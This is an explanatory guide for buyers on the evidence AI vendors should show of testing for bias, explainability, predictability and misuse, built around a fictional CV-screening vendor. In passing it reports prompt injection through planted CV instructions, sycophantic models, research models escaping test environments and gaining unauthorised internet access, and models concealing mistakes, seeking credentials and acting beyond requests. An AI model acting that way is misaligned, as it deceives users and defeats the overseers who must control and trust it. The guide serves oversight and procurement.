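# What Evidence AI Vendors Should Have of Testing for Bias, Explainability, Predictability and Misuse

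## Policies, enforcement records and test results: three kinds of evidence

An AI vendor is an organisation that sells or licenses an AI system, whether or not it built the underlying technology. Its customers include hospitals, banks, employers and government agencies. Before they sign a contract, many of them want to know whether the system treats groups of people fairly, whether anyone can explain its outputs, whether it behaves predictably and whether people can misuse it. Vendors usually say they take these concerns seriously, and may support this with a page of principles, an account of something the company once did, or measurements of the product. Buyers often treat these as interchangeable, although a company can have any one without the others.

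Governments have begun to ask for evidence from AI vendors in their buying guides. The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* advises buyers to look for "evidence of testing, not just assurances". New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation expects vendors to be able to demonstrate how their tool reduces bias.

### The vendor, the buyer and the people affected

The buyer, which laws often call the deployer, is the organisation that purchases the system and uses it on its own customers, staff or applicants. The people affected are those the system scores, ranks, answers or describes. They usually have no contract with the vendor and no say in the purchase.

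Pellworth, a fictional vendor, sells software that scores job applications from 0 to 100. Recruiters see applicants in order of score, and the software puts forward everyone above a threshold. A chat assistant in the same product answers recruiters' questions, such as why one applicant scored 62 and another 80. One customer is a supermarket chain that hires several thousand people a year. If the software tends to give older applicants low scores, the chain may face a lawsuit and Pellworth may lose a customer, while the applicants lose jobs and probably never learn why.

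Pellworth licenses the language model in its product from a large developer, which complicates almost every question a buyer might ask.

### Model and system

Pellworth licenses a model but sells a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) surveys academic definitions of the two terms, along with more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and finds that the boundary between models and systems is often unclear. It proposes a working definition for present-day AI. A model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that uses them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. Under this definition, the standing instructions that a vendor writes for the model are part of the system,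 as is any database the model looks things up in. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction in recital 97, under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

Pellworth wrote the scoring instructions and the code that extracts text from CVs, set the threshold, and built the chat window. The model's developer has probably never seen them, so its tests cannot cover them.

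*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether language models made different interview decisions when CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In a bare version of the task, the models showed minimal bias. When the prompts included details a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the same models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. If the developer had published only the result from the bare version and Pellworth had passed it on to the supermarket chain, the document would have been accurate but close to useless.

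The way a model is asked for a judgment also affects the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran 210 CVs for 14 jobs through four language models and asked for the judgment in six ways. Numerical scores generally separated better-qualified from worse-qualified versions of a CV more reliably than pass/fail verdicts did. When the models compared two candidates side by side, the order of presentation changed which one they picked. The paper concludes that readiness for use is a property of the whole configured system, and that seems the right unit for a buyer to ask about.

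A Shanghai court considered the same division in September 2025, when it convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the defendants argued that the model they had licensed could already produce sexual content. The court looked instead at what they had added: their changes to the standing instructions, their safety settings and the design of the conversations.

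Licensing does limit what a vendor can honestly hand over. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed companies that sell AI to American local governments. Vendors who build on other firms' models often said they could not see the original training data or the model's internals. That is a fair answer to a question about training data, but Pellworth can still run its own finished tool and count how many women and men it puts forward. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) recommends that model developers explain the purpose and limits of their own evaluations to the companies building on their models, so that those companies know what remains for them to test.

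### Bias, explainability, predictability and misuse

Bias means systematically worse outcomes, or higher error rates, for one group of people than for another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Acting as a recruiter, one model (GPT-4o-mini, now old) estimated salaries averaging $899 higher for the male versions. Part of the gap came from wording, because the researchers had also described the women in warmer terms ("understanding") and the men in more assertive or technical ones. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

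Bias in this sense can be unintentional. American law uses the term "disparate impact", which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a policy or practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a group with a protected trait. Nobody can assume the direction of bias either. Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men in salary estimates, Karvonen and Marks found one for women in interview decisions, and Roy and colleagues found little or no bias when they varied candidates' names. These findings need not conflict, because the models, prompts and outputs differed. But the supermarket chain cannot infer Pellworth's bias from someone else's study.

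Explainability is how well people can learn why a system produced a particular output. A common failure is that the system gives a plausible reason that was not the real one. For example, a recruiter asks Pellworth's assistant why an applicant scored low, and it replies that she lacks leadership experience, but the same CV would have scored higher with a man's name on it. Karvonen and Marks saw something similar when models wrote neutral-sounding justifications for decisions that, taken together, were plainly biased. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how well an explanation reflects what actually determined the output, and a fluent explanation can have very little of it.

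Predictability is how far people can anticipate a system's successes, its failures and changes in its behaviour. A customer service agent lacks it if it handles "cancel my subscription" correctly but fails on "end my plan", an example from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether users can tell from a system's stated confidence when it is likely to be wrong, and treats steadiness across rewordings and repeated runs as separate properties. A buyer needs to know about all of these.

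Accuracy is different from predictability. Suppose two screening tools each misjudge one job application in ten. One always misjudges CVs with a career break, and the other errs at random. An employer using the first tool can send every CV with a career break to a human reader, but there is no such remedy for random errors.

Misuse is the use of a system for a harmful or prohibited purpose, by its users or by outsiders who manipulate it. In hiring, an applicant might plant an instruction in a CV for the software to shortlist them, or a recruiter without the authority to do so might tell the system to waive a required qualification. When Roy and colleagues tested both without special protection, the systems followed about 96% of the planted instructions and about 65% of the unauthorised requests. Clearly marking which text was the employer's rules and which was the applicant's material, and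 stating who had permission to do what, reduced those rates to under 6% and about 1% at best, though the benefit varied between models. In this case, the vendor rather than the model's developer has to supply the safeguard.

Misuse also differs from ordinary malfunction. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists intentional misuse and unintended system behaviour as separate risk categories for auditors to examine. The two need different tests, because a tool that performs well for honest users may still fail when someone tries to break it.

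### What the vendor intends, what it did, and how the system behaves

Most of what a vendor provides helps a buyer learn what the vendor intends, whether it has acted on that intention, or how the system behaves when tested.

A policy is a written statement of what the vendor intends, permits or forbids. An enforcement record documents a case in which the vendor applied a policy, for instance by blocking a release or closing a customer's account. A test record documents what was tested, the version, the data and method used, and the result.

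Suppose the supermarket chain asks Pellworth about bias, and Pellworth replies, "We prohibit discrimination." That is a policy. It has some value because the chain can write it into the contract and complain if Pellworth breaks it, but a company could say it sincerely without ever having compared the scores of any two groups.

Pellworth might instead reply, "We withheld a release in March after a failed check." If the records confirm this, the chain learns much more: a check exists, a product can fail it, and someone had the authority to stop a release. The chain still does not know what the check measured or how the version now on sale would perform on it.

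Or Pellworth might send a dated table like this invented one, which covers applications that version 4.2 of the tool scored in May:

| Job | Group | Applicants scored | Put forward | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Women | 412 | 124 | 30% |
| Warehouse | Men | 530 | 212 | 40% |
| Checkout | Women | 610 | 305 | 50% |
| Checkout | Men | 380 | 186 | 49% |

This reply is the least flattering and the most useful. It shows a gap in warehouse jobs and almost none in checkout jobs, so the chain now has something specific to ask about. The numbers don't show why the gap exists (perhaps more of the men hold forklift licences), and a proper test record would need much more detail on data and method.

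OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, released in late April 2025, that made the model behind ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had a policy against this in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked it. The tests it did run generally looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, then began withdrawing it within days.

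The withdrawal is a creditable enforcement record. OpenAI based it on watching the model in use, because it had no prior measurement of sycophancy to act on. OpenAI also reported that it had evaluations for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but had used them more to follow overall progress than to block a launch. In that case, the company had test results but no rule that required it to act on them.

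Evidence on whether companies do what they said they would is patchier. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the US government, and the average score was 53%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the commitment to protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights without saying so. A buyer who has only a vendor's written commitment likewise cannot tell whether the vendor has acted on it.

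Test results can also exist without a vendor policy. In the hiring experiments above, for example, outside researchers measured the models without needing a statement of principles from the vendor.

Regulators and auditors already distinguish between these kinds of evidence. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists what it wants to see before an audit in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index*. On data minimisation (using no more personal data than necessary), it requests the policy and procedures in one entry and the test plan and reports in another. It also requests the outputs of bias testing. Auditors distinguish process audits, which examine how a company governs its work, from technology-oriented audits, which examine the system itself. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *Toward Third-Party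 Assurance of AI Systems* because each gives only an incomplete signal of quality. They note that their method does not establish that a good process causes good results. The same caution applies to much of what vendors offer as proof, including certificates and tallies of banned accounts.

### The documents a buyer is likely to receive

A model card is a developer's description of a model, its intended use, its limits and its test results. A system card does the same for a model and the safeguards and other components around it. Developers use these names inconsistently. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI moved from "model card" to "system card" with GPT-4 and Anthropic with Claude 3.7, while Google kept "model card" for a Gemini document that also covers safety filters in the product. Either kind of card may mix statements of intent with measured results, so the buyer has to sort the contents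 paragraph by paragraph.

A bias audit is a review, usually by an outside party, that reports a system's outcomes by demographic group. Pellworth's table could be the main part of one if someone independent had produced or checked it.

A red-team report describes what happened when people or programs tried to make a system fail or cause harm. Its value to a buyer depends heavily on what was attacked. A report from the developer of Pellworth's licensed model may show the supermarket chain how the model responds to requests for help with a cyberattack. Someone would have to test the finished product with doctored CVs to find out whether an applicant can manipulate Pellworth's software into shortlisting them.

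## What policies and enforcement records can show

Vendors often send their policies first, because they have already written them for publication. The supermarket chain might receive Pellworth's responsible-AI principles, its usage policy and links to the rules set by the company whose model Pellworth licenses. These documents place different obligations on different parties.

### What each kind of policy commits the vendor to

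Of a vendor's policies, responsible-AI principles commit it to the least. If Pellworth writes "We believe hiring should be fair", no finding about its software could show that it broke its word. But an outsider can find out whether Pellworth broke a promise not to release, without an exception signed by its head of product, any version that puts women forward at less than 80% of the rate for men.

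A usage policy mostly binds the customer. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's October 2025 overview, describes the company's usage policies as its expectations for how people should use its products, separate from its rules for model behaviour and from its testing. Pellworth must follow the model developer's policy, and the chain must follow Pellworth's. A clause forbidding recruiters to infer an applicant's religion gives Pellworth grounds to close an account, but doesn't oblige it to look for violations.

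Behaviour rules describe how the model itself should act. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises these rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Spec lets developers who build on OpenAI's models direct them within boundaries OpenAI sets, and lets users direct them within what remains, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If Pellworth licenses such a model, it is the developer, and the Spec does not cover the instructions Pellworth adds.

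Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its Claude models, mostly explains why the models should act in certain ways, but it also sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Both documents commit a developer to a training aim but do not guarantee any particular output.

Release rules state what a developer must have done before a model goes on sale. In 2023 the UK government described the practice as setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific protections at each one, and being prepared to pause if the protections are missing. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* follows this pattern, though the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework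 also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. It matters who these people are because "sufficiently" leaves much to their judgment.

These are the most demanding policies, but they may not cover a buyer's concerns. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers catastrophic risks, as California's frontier AI law defines them, and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act. A company could follow it fully without learning whether a hiring tool underrates older applicants.

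A policy's wording can also show whether it describes current practice or a goal. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before frontier reinforcement learning continues. It called full safety cases, meaning comprehensive evidence-based arguments about risk, "an aspirational north star". This describes a goal, so a buyer shouldn't cite it as current practice.

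### Whether a model follows its rules

When OpenAI published the October Spec, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. So a buyer who read the Spec as a description of the product would be wrong by OpenAI's own account. A company can rewrite a rule quickly, but the model's behaviour comes from training, which takes longer and only approximates the written rules.

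Measuring adherence means writing situations in which a rule applies, putting them to the model and counting how often it complies. OpenAI was doing this by the time of its 2025 Spec. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* lists its methods: AI-generated prompts reviewed by experts, scenarios covering routine and complex cases, and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. For Pellworth, the rule might be that the assistant must not speculate about an applicant's health. The tester would count how often version 4.2 speculates when given, say, 300 recruiter questions that invite it to.

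The value of an adherence test depends heavily on its questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complained that many of the Spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. An adherence test can have the same flaw. If all 300 questions are crude ones that any decent assistant would decline, the chain learns little from a score of 99% about how the assistant would respond to a recruiter who asks whether a two-year gap in a CV is "anything to worry about".

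### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 examine

When asked about testing, vendors also point to certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation governs its AI. The organisation has to assess its AI risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It also has to list which of the standard's controls it uses and justify leaving out the others. A certification body then reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to check that these measures exist and are in use.

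The standard sets no maximum gap between women's and men's selection rates. An auditor might look at one of Pellworth's bias tests to confirm that Pellworth runs them, but the certificate won't report the result. Pellworth could find a large gap, record it, assign someone to deal with it and still keep its certificate. Companies can also limit certification to particular products or offices, so the chain should check that the scope includes the screening tool. A vendor may also cite a standard without claiming to be certified. OpenAI, for example, describes its governance framework as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001, which doesn't mean the framework meets them.

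For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months.

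People mistake Type 2 reports for evidence about the AI because the reports contain test results. The auditor might have picked 25 former employees and checked that Pellworth cut off their access on time, and the report would list any failures. The "processing integrity" criteria concern whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised in light of the company's own objectives, so software that reliably applies a skewed scoring model could satisfy them. If Pellworth had listed a quarterly bias test among its controls, the auditor would check that the test took place. The report also doesn't give the rate at which users can get the assistant to break its rules. The chain still has good reason to want a Type 2 report, since it is about to hand over thousands of people's CVs.

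### Release gates and stop mechanisms

A release gate is a point that a product cannot pass until a particular person or group approves it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, is an unusually detailed example of a policy tied to gates. It followed a July incident in which an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

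OpenAI now takes a model through three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use, and outside parties test the most capable models.

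The document also describes an emergency stop system called Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. According to a fuller Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the stop acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. The 35-second limit is a useful commitment because someone can test it by timing a stop.

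The same account gives times for one incident, so OpenAI's practice can be compared with its rule. On September 20 a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff would immediately pause a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

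It appears that the detection met the standard but the stop missed it by a wide margin. Perhaps the reviewers at first thought the alert was harmless, or the August procedure did not apply to that job. A faster switch might not have helped, because the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. OpenAI says its system now pauses the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, which should remove the wait for a human decision. Few vendors publish enough detail for an outsider to notice a discrepancy like this one, and OpenAI deserves some credit for doing so.

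A buyer should also ask who can block a release. SecurityWeek reported in late 2025 that a panel led by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, can halt releases at OpenAI. At a company of Pellworth's size, the engineer who built the new version may also be the one who approves it.

A vendor can easily leave out exceptions when it describes its release gate. Suppose Pellworth put 11 versions through its bias check last year. Five passed, two failed and were blocked, and four failed but went on sale under exceptions because customers were waiting. If Pellworth tells the chain only about the two blocked releases, its account is true but makes the process look strict. The full log would show that four of the nine versions on sale had failed the check.

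### Blocked releases and incident logs

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the decision to the model's increased persistence in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

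Holding back a flagship product is expensive, so it is much better evidence of seriousness than stating a principle. But, as with Pellworth's withheld release in March, the statements give neither the standard the model had to meet nor its score, so a buyer of the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, would still need that model's own test results.

An incident log records things that went wrong, whether or not they led to a blocked release. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described cases in which OpenAI's models had concealed mistakes, sought credentials they had no permission to use, or uploaded files to public websites. Some entries were usefully specific, such as one in which OpenAI counted 27 affected summaries that a model had written for itself. Any employee may flag future cases, and OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for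 disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, though complex cases can take longer. The oldest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, about 11 months before the disclosure.

The length of a voluntary log doesn't measure how often things go wrong, because it depends on what the company counts as an incident and what it decides to publish. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state said were at least 80 incidents in which AI agents had escaped their testing environments, according to EconoTimes. That figure isn't directly comparable with the six, because the six were one batch of disclosures, not all of them escapes, and the 80 is an allegation in a lawsuit.

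### Abuse reports and the missing denominator

Abuse reports describe what a vendor did about users who broke its usage policy. In its October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since it began such reporting in February 2024. The report's case studies include scams, malware and covert influence campaigns.

This is decent evidence that OpenAI employs people who investigate misuse, that they can connect accounts working together, and that the company acts on what they find. Other vendors can also learn from the case studies what to look for. But a "network" might be three accounts or 300, so the total is a poor measure of scale. It also can't show what share of the abusive networks OpenAI found, because OpenAI has no direct way to count the ones it missed.

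The same problem affects much smaller vendors. Suppose Pellworth tells the chain that it closes 40 accounts a month because recruiters used the assistant to infer applicants' health or religion. That figure is compatible with any of these situations:

| Accounts that broke the rule | Accounts closed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 1% |

The missing denominator is the number in the first column, and tracking closures over time doesn't supply it. If closures rise from 40 to 80, misuse may have doubled, or Pellworth may have become twice as good at spotting it. A low count is no more reassuring, since it can reflect weak enforcement, as with New York City's law on auditing hiring tools.

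### Testing enforcement with planted violations

Pellworth can estimate what share of violations its monitoring catches by creating a known number of violations itself. People outside the monitoring team set up test accounts and ask the assistant 200 questions that break the rule, mixed in with ordinary traffic. The reviewers don't know which accounts are tests. If the reviewers catch 62 of the 200, the monitoring has caught 31% of the test violations.

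The detection rate is 62 ÷ 200, or 31%. A different set of 200 similar questions would give a somewhat different figure, and the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions) runs from about 25% to 38%. Pellworth now has a test record for its enforcement process, and it shows that the monitoring misses roughly two violations in three, even though the 40 monthly closures suggested diligence.

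Dividing 40 by 0.31 gives a rough guess at the real number of offending accounts, about 129 a month. This works only if the planted questions resemble real ones and each account breaks the rule once. Repeat offenders are easier to catch. If every violation had an independent 31% chance of detection, an account with five violations would have an 84% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.69⁵). The chances are probably not independent, though, because a monitor that fails to recognise one kind of question will tend to miss it every time.

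The breakdown by topic also matters, because the 62 catches might consist of 55 out of 100 questions about health and 7 out of 100 about religion. The average would not show that Pellworth barely enforces its rule on religion.

Pellworth should also run ordinary questions through the monitor, because a monitor could catch all 200 violations by flagging everything. If it flags 30 of 2,000 innocent questions, the false alarm rate is 1.5%. At 100,000 questions a month, reviewers would have about 1,500 false alarms to read and could easily overlook real violations among them.

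Outsiders can run this kind of check more credibly than the vendor. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. Pellworth could hire a consultant for a week. Either way, the check measures whether the vendor notices misuse, while red-teaming addresses whether the assistant should have refused.

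### Why buyers should still ask for policies and enforcement records

Despite these limits, policies and enforcement records are worth asking for alongside test records, partly because people test only for problems they have thought of. Suppose a few recruiters start asking Pellworth's assistant which applicants are likely to become pregnant. Even if no test covers such requests, a policy against inferring protected traits already prohibits them, and Pellworth can close the recruiters' accounts the same day.

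Policies also settle who has to act on test results. Pellworth's table of selection rates does not determine whether the next release goes ahead, who investigates a gap or who tells customers. Without a rule for these decisions, test results may have little effect on a launch, as happened at OpenAI in 2025.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest model intended for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity as signs of growing risk. The threshold gave the company a reason to treat this early evidence as urgent.

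On a smaller scale, the chain can similarly ask Pellworth for the complete file on its most recent failed bias check, including the result, the recipient's name, the decision and the retest. If Pellworth says no version has ever failed, the chain should ask what result would count as a failure.

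## What a test record must contain

In its brochure, Pellworth claims "90% accuracy in internal testing" for its screening tool. Vendors' answers on procurement forms are often no more specific. The supermarket chain cannot tell from the brochure what the tool got right, which version Pellworth tested, whose applications it used or how many there were. Nobody can find out later unless someone at Pellworth recorded these details at the time of the test.

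There is no agreed format for test records. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". But guidance for evaluators and orders from the US consumer protection agency already call for many of the same things.

### The exact claim

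A record should start with the claim the vendor wants the test to support. "Accuracy" could mean that the tool chose the people an experienced recruiter would have chosen, that those people later did well in the job, or only that it copied their qualifications correctly from their CVs. Pellworth might score 90% on copying and 60% on matching the recruiter. If the record leaves out the claim, the chain can't tell whether the test is relevant to its decision.

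IntelliVision Technologies, whose facial recognition software lets people unlock home security systems, advertised "zero gender or racial bias" without defining the claim. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had no testing to support the claim.

IntelliVision had outside test results, but they contradicted its claims. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company had submitted its algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the published error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The company also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but as of December 2023 its algorithms were outside NIST's top 100 for how often they failed to match two images of the same person. It had advertised training on "millions of faces", but the FTC said these were images of about 100,000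 people plus altered copies.

In a statement in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, supported the case but refused to define "bias". He wrote that it could mean unequal error rates, or could depend on the developers' intentions or diligence. Because IntelliVision had not chosen a definition, it needed evidence for every reasonable reading of its claim, including equal error rates. A narrow claim therefore protects the vendor too. Pellworth would find it much easier to support "in May, version 4.2 put women forward for checkout jobs at about the same rate as men" than "our tool is unbiased".

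### The system version, its settings and the test data

The record should identify the vendor's version number, the underlying model, the standing instructions, the threshold and the date of the test. Without these details, the chain cannot tell whether the test covered the product it will use. Vendors sometimes offer the model developer's benchmark scores instead, but the CV experiments by Karvonen and Marks showed that a bare model's results may not carry over to the finished product. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, a guide from a research programme on AI evaluation, recommends a dated configuration record that ties the vendor's general documents to the exact service on offer. It also recommends that the parties define in advance which changes would invalidate the old results.

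The record also needs to state where the test applications came from, which jobs they were for, how many people they covered, which groups those people belonged to and whom the tester left out. Pellworth's 90% could come entirely from applications for office jobs, in which case it is weak evidence about warehouse workers.

Workado, a company selling a detector of AI-written text, claimed over 98% accuracy. Its customers mostly wanted to check material such as marketing copy. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing and correctly classified about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. Workado settled, and CyberScoop reported that it must now have evidence for a claim when it first makes it and each time it repeats it. That requirement would be hard to meet for any vendor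 that still advertises test results from a version it has since replaced.

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, which can include published tests and their answers. A model trained on the answers may score higher than it would on new questions, a problem evaluators call contamination. It can also happen inside a small company. If Pellworth's engineers adjust the scoring instructions until the tool does well on 50 CVs, and then report its score on the same 50, the score only measures how well they tuned the tool to those CVs. The record should therefore state who used the test data, for what and when, so that readers can tell whether a high score reflects skill or familiarity with the test.

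### The metric, the counts and the uncertainty

Even with good data, "accuracy" can hide what a buyer most wants to know. Suppose 1,000 people apply for store manager jobs, and recruiters judge 100 of them suitable. These three invented tools all make the right decision 900 times:

| Tool | Suitable applicants put forward (of 100) | Unsuitable applicants put forward (of 900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
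| A | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| B | 60 | 60 | 90% |
| C | 95 | 95 | 90% |

Tool A rejects everyone, while Tool C finds almost every suitable applicant but gives recruiters 190 people to interview. A tool's recall is the share of suitable applicants it finds, and its precision is the share of its picks that are suitable. An employer may care more about one than the other, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out. The network, which includes nine countries and the European Union, also advises evaluators who use a program for grading to check a representative sample of its grades against human ones.

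The record must give counts as well as percentages. If Pellworth's 90% means 45 correct out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If it means 900 out of 1,000, the interval is about 88% to 92%. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. A chain that needs at least 85% accuracy could be fairly comfortable with the larger test, but the smaller one doesn't rule out a true rate below 85%.

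These figures use Wilson's method. Where p is the share correct, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Wilson's interval contains every true rate that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors of it. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 82% to 98% for 45 out of 50, which is too optimistic. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that this formula's interval shrinks to zero width on a perfect score, as if ten successes out of ten proved that the system never fails. The choice matters less with more data. For 264 correct out of 300, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives 84.3% to 91.7% for the simple interval and 83.8% to 91.2% for Wilson's. *How to Run Statistics over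 LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on small evaluations and chose Wilson's for pass/fail results.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which cases ended up in the test, so a test on a thousand unrepresentative CVs will produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 300 trials, that is 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of getting through 300 trials without a failure, and a system that fails more often has a smaller chance. So 1% is roughly the upper limit at 95% confidence.

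A 1% failure rate could mean 1,000 bad answers a month if recruiters ask Pellworth's assistant 100,000 questions. Pellworth would need about 3,000 clean trials to bring the limit down to 0.1%. The trials also have to be independent. If the tester wrote 10 questions and reworded each one 30 times, the evidence may be closer to 10 trials than to 300, and 10 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of about 26%. No finite number of trials can establish a rate of zero, so testing could never have fully supported the word IntelliVision chose.

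### Pass marks and selective reporting

A result means more if the vendor decided beforehand what would count as a failure. Suppose Pellworth's rule is to block any version that puts women forward at less than 80% of the rate for men. In the May figures for version 4.2, the warehouse rates were 30% for women and 40% for men. Women's rate was therefore 75% of men's, and the version fails. But if Pellworth combines the warehouse and checkout applicants, the rates become 42.0% and 43.7%, women's rate is 96% of men's, and the version passes. Both calculations are correct, so unless the record shows that Pellworth chose between them before it saw the figures, the chain cannot rule out that Pellworth picked the one that gave a pass.

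This is a form of selective reporting, which means choosing the best run, dataset or threshold and leaving out the others. It can produce impressive numbers without anyone inventing data. A tool that is right 80% of the time will, by luck, get at least 45 out of 50 (90%) about once in 20 attempts. If Pellworth tries it on ten separate batches of 50 applications, there is a 39% chance that at least one batch will reach 90%. Pellworth could publish that batch with an accurate count and a correctly calculated Wilson interval, but the interval would be meaningless because it is valid only if nobody chose the batch for its score.

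The vendor should record how many tests it ran and what each one found. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report the number of runs and the results of each major variation, and to confirm whether the score they report is the highest they obtained under any condition. A high score is worrying in that field, so a developer might prefer to omit it. The chain should ask Pellworth for its lowest score instead, because a low score is the worrying result in Pellworth's tests.

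Engineers run dozens of informal tests while building a product, and expecting a report on each would be unreasonable. A sensible compromise is for the vendor to report on one final test, run once on data kept from the engineers, with the metric and pass mark fixed beforehand. If the vendor has to change the procedure partway through, it can log what it changed, why, and how the change affected the results, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to do.

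### Who ran the test, what failed and how to repeat it

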